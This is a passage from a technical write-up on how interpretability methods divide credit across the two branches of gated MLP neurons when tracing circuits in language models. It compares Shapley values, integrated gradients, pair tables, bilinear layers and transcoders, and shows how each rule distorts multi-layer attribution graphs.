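These credits are complete only for the neuron with its sigmoid frozen at the clean value. In the two-run example they add up to about 5.3, which differs from the neuron's actual change because the real sigmoid is lower than the frozen one on the corrupted prompt. Using the gate value SiLU(g) as the variable avoids this gap when splitting credit between the branches, but another rule is then needed to divide the gate's credit among the components.

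The frozen rules are also Shapley values, but with different baselines. The frozen-gate rule uses a baseline where the gate has its actual value and the linear reading is zero. The gate doesn't change from this baseline, so it gets no credit, and the linear branch gets the whole activation. Freezing the linear branch corresponds to the opposite baseline, where the linear reading has its actual value and the gate is zero.

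A researcher with no particular baseline in mind may want to average over many, but the result depends on how the average is taken. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of two features that are both 1 half of the time and both 0 the other half. The product averages ½, so at the point where both features are 1 there is a credit of ½ to divide. If the baseline draws the features independently, the average product drops to ¼ and the credit rises to ¾. Setting each feature to its own average also gives a baseline product of ¼. The two readings of a double-checking neuron are probably correlated too, so baselines taken from real prompts would leave a different total to divide than baselines built from separate averages.

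Some versions of the Shapley value replace missing features with their expected values given the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such a method can credit a feature the model never uses. In their example, the function is y², so a second feature x has no effect. At a rare data point where x and y are both 5, each feature gets 11.25 in credit, because knowing x is enough to predict y there. In a circuit graph, this would add an edge from a component to a neuron that doesn't read it.

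### The choice of players

With σ(g) frozen and a zero baseline, grouping the contributions differently does not change their total credits, whether a researcher treats each a_i and each b_i as a separate player or merges several attention heads into one layer. With the true SiLU, grouping can change the Shapley values. Merging components 1 and 2 of the example neuron into a single player changes component 3's credit from −0.33 to −0.15, though component 3 itself is unchanged. With integrated gradients, a merged player's credit is still the sum of its components' credits, because all the contributions grow together.

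Counting the sigmoid as a third player changes how credit is divided between the branches. The sigmoid of zero is ½, so an absent sigmoid still leaves a factor of ½ in the product. At g = 3 and u = 2, the product without the sigmoid is therefore 3. The sigmoid adds the remaining 2.72 in the third of orders where it arrives last, and nothing in the others. Its share is about 0.9, and g and u get about 2.4 each. The gate branch, which includes both g and the sigmoid, gets 58% of the total.

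If all N factors start at zero, their product stays zero until the last factor is set to its actual value, so that factor gets all the credit. Each factor is last equally often across the possible orderings, so its Shapley value is 1/N of the product. The uniform rule in *AttnLRP* (2024) gives the same split, and the paper relates one of its rules to Shapley values. But this result holds only if the method treats the product as a whole. You et al. apply equal splitting step by step to 2·3·4 = 24. If the model computes 2·3 first, the factors 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12, respectively. If it computes 3·4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Shapley values for the whole product would give each factor 8.

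Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection to Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. Its credits depend on how the network arranges its computation and not only on the function it computes. The half rule gives the Shapley value for one gated neuron with its sigmoid frozen, but a backward pass that uses the rule at every layer doesn't yield the Shapley values of the model.

### Integrated gradients inside a model

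Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a model's inputs. Circuit tracing requires credits for internal units, and Arora and colleagues distinguish three ways to adapt the method, which differ in what they interpolate.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance. Conductance moves the model's inputs from baseline to actual values and uses the chain rule to pick out the part of each gradient that passes through a given unit. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that the total for a unit is the integral of its gradient along the path the unit follows as the inputs move. In practice, the method multiplies the unit's gradient at each step by the unit's change in that step and adds up the results.

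IG-inputs also interpolates the model's inputs. It averages the unit's gradient over all the steps, then multiplies that average by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues consider the path misspecified but call the method a reasonable approximation if the unit changes at a roughly constant rate.

IG-activations moves the unit itself from its baseline value to its actual one and runs the rest of the model on the actual input.

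The three differ clearly on a gated neuron. Suppose that as the inputs move, the linear reading grows steadily from 0 to 3, while the gate value grows as 2α², slowly at first, from 0 to 2. The activation then goes from 0 to 6.

| Method | Gate value | Linear reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| IG-inputs | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| IG-activations, one branch at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |
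| IG-activations, both branches together | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Conductance is complete, but the way it divides credit depends on how earlier layers respond to half-strength inputs. IG-inputs leaves a sixth of the activation unattributed, because the gate value changes fastest when its gradient is largest and a plain average of the gradient doesn't account for this.

Applying IG-activations to only one branch brings back the doubling. When a single variable moves, the integral equals the full change in output, so the method gives the effect of patching that variable, which is its removal effect when the baseline is zero. Applied to the example neuron's upstream components one by one, it gives 4.25, 8.57 and 0.43, regardless of the curvature. The method is therefore useful for predicting the effects of interventions, but its results are not shares of the output. Moving both branches together restores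 completeness and gives the equal split.

None of these divisions is needed if the unit of interest is the activation h itself, because h is already the product. Arora and colleagues compute their IG-activations scores on h when they select neurons. The question of how to divide the product arises when they trace edges from a neuron back to earlier ones.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on the filters of an image classifier. They removed filters one at a time and compared the drop in the predicted class's score with the credit each method gave the filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient-times-activation and 0.79 for conductance. They note that removing single units resembles taking a gradient, which favours gradient-times-activation. Conductance was better at finding informative filters in a second test, where they trained small classifiers on only the five filters each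 method ranked highest. Averaged over four tasks, these classifiers were right 69% of the time using conductance's ranking and 57% using that of gradient-times-activation.

### Cost

Computing Shapley values directly takes too many model runs to be practical for a whole model. Sundararajan and colleagues count one run per input for a single order of adding the inputs, so a 100 by 100 pixel image needs 10,000 runs per order. They report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes for IG-activations and one for RelP. Moving every internal unit separately would multiply the computation by the number of units.

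The number of steps matters less than where in each step the method takes the gradient. Arora and colleagues' sum takes it at the end of each step. For a product that starts from zero, n steps then give (n + 1)/n times the activation, or 10% too much with 10 steps. The gradient of a product changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so a single gradient at the halfway point would be exact.

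Using several steps is worth the extra computation where the SiLU bends. In the earlier example of a closed gate that opens, g rises from −6 to 3 with u at 2, and the gradient at the closed end predicted a change of −0.22, while the true change is 5.75. Ten steps with the gradient taken at the end of each step give 6.73. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step gives 5.74 and requires only one more gradient.

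### Gates, values and the case for symmetry

The argument for an equal split now rests on anonymity, which Sun and Sundararajan defend by saying that there is no prior reason to treat the variables differently. The variables in their examples are of very different kinds. An advertiser's spending is the number of clicks times the price per click, and a manufacturer's import bill is a quantity times a price times an exchange rate. Dividing a change in the bill equally doesn't imply that the quantity and the exchange rate play the same role.

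The objection, as with signal-take-all in LSTMs, is that gates and values play different roles. *Asymmetric Shapley values* makes this objection precise by dropping the symmetry axiom and giving more weight to some orders of arrival than others, so that causes can arrive before their effects. With a zero baseline, a gate that always arrives first gets no credit, so signal-take-all is an asymmetric Shapley value with all its weight on that order.

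You et al. report evidence from attention that seems to favour this. In BERT, treating the attention weights as constants matched removal effects better than splitting the credit equally, mainly in the middle and late layers. The reason is probably partly arithmetic, since removing the value removes the whole product, while an equal split credits the value with only half of it. The comparison also changes how the softmax is treated, so it can't show which change is responsible.

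For a SwiGLU neuron, the causal version of the objection is weak because neither projection causes the other. Any reason to prefer one order would have to come from what a particular neuron does.

Even where one branch clearly acts as a switch, the choice of baseline can account for this without an asymmetric rule. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They suggest using the applicant's own age in the baseline. Age then gets no credit, although it still affects the decision, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can influence. The same approach works for a neuron that passes on the word "review" where a verb is due. With a baseline prompt that leaves the gate open, the symmetric formula gives the linear branch all the credit for the word. A baseline with the same word but no verb due would give the credit to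 the gate instead.

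## Avoiding the split with paired terms or a replacement layer

Every rule so far produces one number per upstream component, so it has to divide the mixed terms between components. A researcher can avoid this by crediting each mixed term to a pair of components, or by replacing the MLP layer with an approximation that contains no products.

### The pair table

If SiLU's multiplier σ(g) is held fixed, the activation is a sum of terms σ(g)·a_i·b_j, where a_i is component i's contribution to the gate input and b_j is component j's contribution to the linear factor. The example neuron has nine such terms, which fit in a table.

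| Gate factor from | Linear factor from 1 | Linear factor from 2 | Linear factor from 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0 | 5.72 | −1.91 | 3.81 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 2.86 | −0.95 | 1.91 |
| Column sum | 0 | 8.57 | −2.86 | 5.72 |

The largest cell combines component 1's evidence that a verb is due with component 2's evidence for "review". It equals the whole activation only because the other three non-zero cells happen to sum to zero.

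The earlier rules are all ways of adding up this table.

- The row sums are the credits from freezing the linear branch, and the column sums are those from freezing the gate.
- The half rule averages a component's row sum and column sum. Other conserving weights on the two branches give other weighted averages.
- The fixed-multiplier gradient adds the two sums in full, which counts the diagonal cell twice.
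- Removing a component deletes its row and its column. With σ(g) frozen, the removal effect is the row sum plus the column sum minus the diagonal cell, or 3.81, 8.57 and 0. The true effects differ slightly because the sigmoid also moves.

A conserving split reduces nine cells to three numbers, and very different tables can give the same three numbers. Suppose three neurons write in the same direction, each reads only one component, and their activations are 1.91, 4.29 and −0.48. The half rule gives the components the same credits as in the example neuron. But removing component 1 would lower their total by only 1.91 and leave component 2's contribution unchanged, whereas in the example neuron it would also make component 2 contribute much less.

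The table also predicts the effect of removing several components together. Without components 1 and 2, only the cell of −0.95 remains, so the activation falls by 6.67. The effects of removing them separately add up to 12.38, because that sum counts the cell of 5.72 twice.

### Interaction indices

In game theory, interaction indices extend the Shapley value from single players to groups. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines one that works as follows for groups of up to two players.

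1. A single player i gets what it earns alone, v({i}) − v(∅).
2. For a pair i and j, let T be the set of players who arrive before both of them in a random order. The pair gets the average over all orders of v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The expression for the pair is zero if the two players don't interact. For a neuron with σ(g) frozen, it equals σ(g)·(a_i·b_j + a_j·b_i) for every T, so the order of arrival doesn't matter. A single component gets σ(g)·a_i·b_i. The Shapley-Taylor index is therefore the pair table with cells (i, j) and (j, i) merged, so it doesn't show which of the two components opened the gate.

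The older Shapley interaction index gives the pairs the same scores here, but gives each single player its ordinary Shapley value. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that those values already add up to the full output, so the single and pair scores together differ from the output by the sum of the pair scores.

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Shapley-Taylor index, true SiLU |
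|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 alone | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Component 2 alone | 4.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Component 3 alone | −0.48 | −0.95 | −0.73 |
| Components 1 and 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.65 |
| Components 1 and 3 | −1.91 | −1.91 | −1.76 |
| Components 2 and 3 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.56 |
| Sum, before rounding | 12.38 | 5.72 | 5.72 |

The true SiLU adds a term of 1.10 that requires all three components, because the gate's curve makes the effect of one gate contribution depend on the other. The Shapley-Taylor index divides this term equally among the three pairs, so the splitting problem returns, now among pairs instead of single components. Tsai and colleagues object that the index assigns such higher-order terms to the largest groups it reports. Their alternative uses weighted regression to fit scores for singles and pairs to the values of all groups. With σ(g) frozen, the neuron's output has only single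 and pair terms, so the fit is exact and the two methods agree.

Some pairwise methods don't recover the table. Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a continuous analogue of the Shapley-Taylor index, applies integrated gradients twice. On a product of two inputs, it gives half the credit to the pair and a quarter to each input alone.

### Bilinear layers

The pair table of a SwiGLU neuron holds for only one prompt because σ(g) changes with the input. A bilinear layer has no activation function, so its table is exact and its weights fix how strongly any two directions interact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) build their analysis on this in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. Each neuron has an interaction matrix, the outer product of its two weight vectors. A weighted sum of these matrices describes how every pair of input directions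 affects a chosen output direction.

Both factors take the same vector as input, so only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the output, and Pearce and colleagues discard the rest. In the pair table, this means replacing cells (i, j) and (j, i) with their average. The row sums of the averaged table equal the half-rule credits.

They then decompose the symmetric matrix into eigenvectors, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares with no mixed terms between eigenvectors. For a single product this is school algebra:

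g·u = ((g + u)/2)² − ((g − u)/2)²

In the example neuron, 6 = 6.25 − 0.25. The mixed terms reappear if a researcher assigns credit to upstream components, because each reading that gets squared is a sum over those components.

Pearce and colleagues illustrate the method with a circuit they picked by hand from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that a second, trained network has picked out, usually because it stands for something recognisable. One output feature responds to negations such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features that promote negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as one product of two nearly perpendicular readings would. A sentiment feature alone activates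 both eigenvectors about equally, so the effects cancel, but adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. These two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active.

Bias terms act as an extra component with a constant value, which adds a row and a column to the table. A baseline taken from another prompt also adds a row, which pairs the baseline gate reading with each change in u, and a column, which pairs the baseline linear reading with each change in g.

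Removing the activation function raised the loss only slightly in their tests. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and SwiGLU's was 1.321. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

They also converted an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by replacing σ(g) with σ(β·g) and lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½ for every input, so the fixed multiplier is exact. After another 280 million tokens of training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same fine-tuning without the change. The resulting table is exact for the converted model, which differs slightly from the original.

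### Pairs of features in attention

Attention contains a similar product. A head's score for attending from one position to another, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key, and each is a linear reading of the residual stream at its own position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, credit this score to pairs:

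1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features, decomposes the residual stream at both positions. A bias and an error term make up the difference.
2. Multiplying out the dot product gives one term for each query-side part and key-side part.
3. The terms add up to the score, and the researcher reads them in order of size.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to the banana when the colour was correct, and others when it was wrong. The interaction of "yellow" with "banana" raised attention scores in the first group and lowered them in the second, and "red" with "banana" did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the model's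 answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Crediting the colour and the fruit separately would not have shown that these heads respond to whether the two match.

In another prompt, the model had to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. Interactions across these two pairings were weak. This pattern requires more than one gated neuron, because within a single neuron every component with a gate contribution multiplies every component with a linear contribution. A layer can produce it because the layer's table is a sum over neurons.

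The pairs explain a score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues also have the scores for those positions, but they have no automatic way to find which positions matter.

### The number of pairs

Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this approach and warned of "a quadratic explosion in complexity". A neuron that reads from 1,000 components has a table of a million cells, or 500,500 after merging. Storing one neuron's table is easy, because the 2,000 contributions to g and u determine all of it. These contributions also speed up the search for large cells, which can occur only where both contributions are fairly large. The result is hard to present, because a graph with 257 neurons has at most about 33,000 edges between two neurons but about 2.8 million combinations of two sources and a target.

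Small cells can be dropped from the table, but it then needs a remainder, because the cells have signs and large ones may cancel. In the example neuron, keeping only the cells above 2 leaves 5.72 and 2.86, which add up to 50% more than the activation, so the remainder is −2.86.

Dhamdhere and colleagues save computation differently, by calculating interactions only among features with high individual credit. This could discard component 3, whose half-rule credit of −0.48 is the smallest of the three, although it takes part in cells of −1.91 and 2.86. For attention, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reduces the number of parts instead. It looks for a few low-dimensional subspaces that carry the interaction and measures how much of the score they leave unexplained.

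A graph can show each retained pair as a junction, with one arrow from the gate's source and one from the value's source. It can also show g and u as separate nodes that meet at a multiplication sign. This needs at most 2,000 edges for 1,000 components, and each edge carries an exact a_i or b_i, but the edges don't show how much of h each one accounts for. Kamath and colleagues leave the pairs out of the graph and label each edge with the attention heads that carried it. The reader can open a head to see its pairs.

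Pairs are also hard to follow through several layers. With the sigmoids frozen, the terms of a neuron that takes input from other gated neurons can have four factors each, and after ten such layers they can have 1,024. A tracing method has to decide at each neuron which sources to follow further. If it ranks them by giving each a single score, and the scores have to add up to the neuron's total, it still needs a rule for splitting the pairs.

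### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with one that is easier to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a much wider layer to imitate the original layer's output while keeping few of its units, called features, active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which writes to it. Its activation is

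z = ReLU(e·x + bias)

where x is the normalised stream. The training compares only inputs and outputs, so it works in the same way whether or not the original layer is gated.

A transcoder feature takes one linear reading, so earlier features contribute to it additively. The edge from feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

edge = z_i · (d_i·e_j)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it stays the same across prompts while the activation z_i can change. A gated neuron would have two such dot products, one with each projection, and would multiply the totals. For an active feature, the incoming edges and the bias add up to the activation, so there is no remaining credit to divide.

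Because the weights are a separate factor, researchers can study a feature without reading the text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues used a GPT-2 Small feature's connections to features for semicolons, surnames and years to guess, correctly, that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The edge between two features then sums the contributions of all the source feature's decoder vectors that write before the target reads. They do this to shorten paths, because a chain of similar features in successive layers can collapse into one. On one analogy prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

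### circuit-tracer on gated models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) implemented this method in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library. It supports several gated models, including Gemma 2 (2B), Llama 3.2 (1B) and Qwen 3 up to 14B parameters, and its PyPI page also lists Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS (20B). The library builds a graph in five steps.

1. It runs the model on the prompt and records which transcoder features are active.
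2. It adds an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output.
3. It selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
4. From each selected token and each feature it is tracing, it runs a backward pass with the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the outputs of the original MLP layers frozen. Combining the resulting gradient with each source's activation and decoder vector gives the edges.
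5. It prunes nodes and edges with little influence on the selected tokens.

Because step 4 freezes the MLP outputs, the gradient never enters the gate or up projections. The same code therefore works for SwiGLU, GeGLU and ungated layers, without a half rule or frozen branch.

Hanna and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The most likely answer became Sacramento, and Austin's probability fell from 0.441 to 0.087, so the graph had identified features that influence the answer in a gated model.

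### Reconstruction error and the hidden gate

The edges are exact for the replacement, which only approximates the model. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a small 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5% with 10 million features. When these features replaced all the small model's MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

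Error nodes restore the exact activations on the prompt being studied, but they have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what led to the refusal. Mistakes in calculating error nodes also affect the rest of the graph. Decode Research, which maintains the library, fixed a bug that had inflated the error nodes for some transcoders of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 because the calculation ignored a direct connection from the transcoder's input to its output.

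Even a transcoder with no error doesn't show what opened the original gate. Suppose a feature responds to "review" only where a verb is due. It can add the evidence for the word to the evidence for a verb and activate only if the sum passes a threshold. If each source contributes 1 and the bias is −1.5, the activation is 0.5. Removing either source reduces the activation to zero, an effect of 0.5, yet the graph shows two edges of 1. The edges don't show that the sources depend on each other, because that dependence is now in the bias. They also don't show which source acted through the original gate projection and which through the up projection.

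Sums of such features can only approximate a product, so the multiplication may cause some of the reconstruction error on gated models. Ameisen and colleagues mention a more general cause, which is that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

Low error on ordinary text also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. Some transcoder features favoured large numbers whatever the year in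 the prompt, so they would support 62 as an answer after 90. GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so multiplicative gating can't explain this mismatch.

Transcoders are also hard to combine with the pairs of attention features. Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which head carried each edge, but the number of routes through attention grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer and took gradients through the original MLPs between them. In a gated model, taking those gradients would again require a rule for the product.

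*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to check a replacement for all the MLP layers by running it twice, once with the original model's activations as input to each layer and once with its own, which include errors from earlier layers. If the replacement reproduced each layer's computation exactly, the two runs would give similar results. The paper also proposes decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. This method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than both kinds of transcoder, though part of the advantage may come from training on the model's final output instead of layer by layer.

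## How the split shapes a multi-layer circuit graph

Researchers who keep the original gated neurons need a rule for the product at every layer they trace through, and its effects compound with depth. A factor of 2 at each neuron becomes a factor of 32 along a path through five neurons.

### From layers to paths

Elhage and colleagues analyse models that contain only attention layers with a technique they call path expansion. With the attention patterns frozen, each layer applies a linear map L to the stream and adds the result back, which amounts to multiplying the stream by (1 + L). If E is the embedding and U is the final map from the stream to the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token), a two-layer model computes

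output = U·(1 + L_2)·(1 + L_1)·E = U·E + U·L_1·E + U·L_2·E + U·L_2·L_1·E

Each of the four terms is a path from a token to the output: direct, through layer 1, through layer 2, or through both. Since a layer is a sum over heads, a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two, or 169 in total. The number of two-head paths grows with the square of the depth, and the number of three-head paths grows with the cube.

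Elhage and colleagues also tested whether the longer paths matter by running the model repeatedly. In each run, they gave later layers the head outputs saved from the previous run, which limits how many heads in a row a path can cross. The two-head paths had little effect on the loss in their two-layer model, though the researchers thought such paths might matter much more in larger models.

The expansion stops at a GELU layer, which isn't linear. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, extended it to a bilinear layer that follows one attention layer. Multiplying out the two readings gives four kinds of term. The embedding can supply both factors, heads can supply both, or the embedding can supply one and a head the other, in either order. With 12 heads that is again 169 terms, but each one now joins two paths, one for each factor, and is zero if either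 path contributes zero.

A SwiGLU layer with σ(g) frozen expands in the same way. Sharkey leaves the deeper models as an exercise, but the terms are easy to count in a toy model with one gated neuron per layer and no attention. If the stream entering a layer has T terms, the neuron's product has T² terms and the stream leaving the layer has T + T².

| Gated layers | Terms in the exact expansion | Routes in a gradient | Paths if the layers were linear |
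|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 81 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 243 | 32 |

Gradient methods avoid the exact expansion by following one path at a time and treating the other factor of each product as a fixed number. At each gated neuron, the path can enter through the gate branch or the linear branch. It can also bypass the layer, so even with one neuron per layer, there are three choices at each layer and 3^L routes through L layers. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 1.9 quadrillion routes. A backward pass sums them without listing each one, but the rule for the product determines each route's weight.

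### How the weights compound

Suppose a conserving rule sends a fraction μ_gate of the credit into the gate branch and μ_up into the linear branch. A route that enters j gates and k − j linear branches then carries the weight

μ_gate^j · μ_up^(k−j)

A path through k gated neurons has 2^k such routes, and by the binomial theorem their weights sum to (μ_gate + μ_up)^k, which is 1. Gradients with the fixed-multiplier SiLU give every route a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 2^k. The path's total attribution is therefore 2^k times what it would be under the half rule.

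For example, if the output is x + (x²)² and x = 1, the direct path contributes 1. The long path runs through two neurons that each square their input, and it also contributes 1. Gradient-times-input credits the direct path with 1 and the long path with 4, so a reader of the graph would conclude that the long path produced 80% of the output. The half rule credits each path with 1.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) halve the gradient at the products of query and key, of attention weight and value, and of the two MLP branches. The gradient along a path is therefore halved more times than in RelP, which halves it only at the MLP. Their explanations got worse in most tests when they left out the halving.

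Across a whole graph, uncorrected doubling inflates the credit of early components most, because that credit has passed back through more gated layers. Suppose 10% of the conserved credit at each layer passes through the neurons, 90% bypasses them, and nothing cancels. Without the half rule, the total grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer. After 30 layers it is about 17 times too large, and a threshold set as a percentage of the output would keep far too many early components.

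Unequal weights also compound, even though they conserve the total. With μ_gate = 0.2 and μ_up = 0.8, the linear branch has four times the weight of the gate branch at one neuron. Across five neurons, the route that always takes the linear branch has 1,024 times the weight of the route that always takes the gate branch.

No splitting rule addresses the effect of normalisation. The contribution of every path through a layer is also divided by that layer's frozen normalisation factor, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

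### Components that fade out

The half rule has the opposite problem with a component that acts only by opening gates. In an example chain of five neurons in successive layers, the component alone supplies the first neuron's gate reading, and each neuron alone supplies the gate reading of the next. Other parts of the model supply all five linear readings. The fifth neuron adds 10% of the logit.

Removing the component sets the first gate reading to zero. SiLU(0) is zero, so the first neuron outputs zero, which sets the second gate reading to zero, and so on through the chain. The logit falls by 10%. The half rule passes back 5% at the fifth neuron's gate, then 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and 0.3125%, which is below the 0.5% threshold that Arora and colleagues used for their graph about Dallas.

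The source of each linear reading has the same removal effect as the component, because a zero anywhere in the chain stops it.

| Source | Removal effect | Fixed-multiplier gradient | Half rule | Gate frozen | Linear branch frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component at the first gate | 10% | 10% | 0.31% | 0 | 10% |
| Linear reading of neuron 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.31% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear reading of neuron 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.63% | 0 | 0 |
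| Linear reading of neuron 3 | 10% | 10% | 1.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear reading of neuron 4 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear reading of neuron 5 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Sum, before rounding | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The gradient predicts every removal effect correctly here because no source feeds both branches of a neuron. In the squaring example, one source feeds both branches twice, so the gradient overstates the removal effect by a factor of four, while the half rule matches it. The correction needed to predict a removal therefore depends on which sources feed each branch of the neurons along the path, so no fixed factor is right in every case.

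The half-rule credits add up correctly as shares, but they rank the six sources by how close they are to the output. A Shapley value over the whole chain would give each source a sixth of the 10%, or 1.67%, and all six would stay in the graph. In general, a component that only opens gates stays above the threshold for at most log2(removal effect / threshold) gates. For an effect of 10% and a threshold of 0.5%, the limit is four gates.

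Components this one-sided are probably unusual, since most write something to both branches and reach the output along several paths, whose credits add. But Edin and colleagues name the one-sided case as a weakness of their method. Halving assumes that both factors depend fully on the component, and they call it "too coarse a correction" for one that contributes more to one factor than to the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.3% would recover the component in the chain but make the graph bigger.

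### Distortions by rule

| Rule | Effect over several gated layers |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inflates long paths through open gates, by a factor that varies with g; can reverse the sign of the total at nearly closed gates |
| Fixed-multiplier gradient | Doubles credit at every crossing, so long paths and early components look too important |
| Half rule | Conserves the total, but a component that feeds one branch loses half its credit at every crossing |
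| Gate frozen | Drops a component at the first neuron where it acts only through the gate, along with everything that feeds it only by that path |
| Linear branch frozen | Keeps what opened the gates and drops what supplied the values |

Signs are hard to interpret under all of these rules. Take a neuron with gate reading g = −1 and linear reading u = −2. SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so the two negative readings produce a positive activation of 0.54. If one component supplies the gate reading and another the linear reading, the half rule gives each of them +0.27. On a prompt where the gate reading is +1 and the linear reading is unchanged, the activation is −1.46 and the second component's credit becomes −0.73, although its output is the same. A positive edge therefore means that a component raised the activation on this prompt, even if its output points against the neuron's weights.

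The choice of rule can also determine the sign of a component's attribution when the component feeds both branches in opposite directions, as component 3 of the example neuron does. Signs multiply along the path, so two wrong signs in a row give the start of the path the right sign, which makes the error in the middle harder to notice.

Negative activations are too common to ignore. Arora and colleagues interpret each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and of the 23 neurons they picked by hand for the Dallas question, they list 13 with a minus sign.

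Component 3's two routes also partly cancel. Under the half rule, its gate route contributes +0.95 and its linear route −1.43, so the graph shows one thin edge of −0.48. If the researcher removes thin edges, this also removes everything upstream that reached the neuron through component 3. Recording the two routes as separate edges would prevent this, but would double the number of edges into each neuron.

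*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures cancellation at the level of neurons, edges and paths. It moves the input along a straight line from a baseline to its target value and adds up the small effects that pass along each path. At each level, a layer's contributions sum to the same change in output, so the positive and negative totals can be compared between levels. Cancellation was widespread at every level. A neuron with a small net contribution can lie on paths whose large contributions offset each other.

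A component's direct effect on the output can cancel against its effect through later layers. Kramár and colleagues partly remedy this by setting the gradient to zero at a downstream layer that carries the indirect effect. Two of the most significant false negatives this corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The remedy works between layers, so it wouldn't separate the two branches of a single neuron.

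Researchers using existing software may not know which distortion to expect. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, includes a method that runs the same propagation on GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and others. Its documentation lists splitting the cross term in gated MLPs as an approximation. GPT-2 has no such term, so a difference between a GPT-2 circuit and a Llama circuit could come partly from the tool's approximation.

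### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues place their nodes after the product, so a neuron's score is h times the gradient of the output with respect to h. Jantsch and colleagues score neurons the same way. The split at a neuron therefore affects only its incoming edges.

The split affects the scores of neurons in earlier layers. The gradient for a neuron in layer 5, for example, passes back through the gates of later layers, and the split rule applies at each one. Only neurons in the last layer have scores that don't depend on the split.

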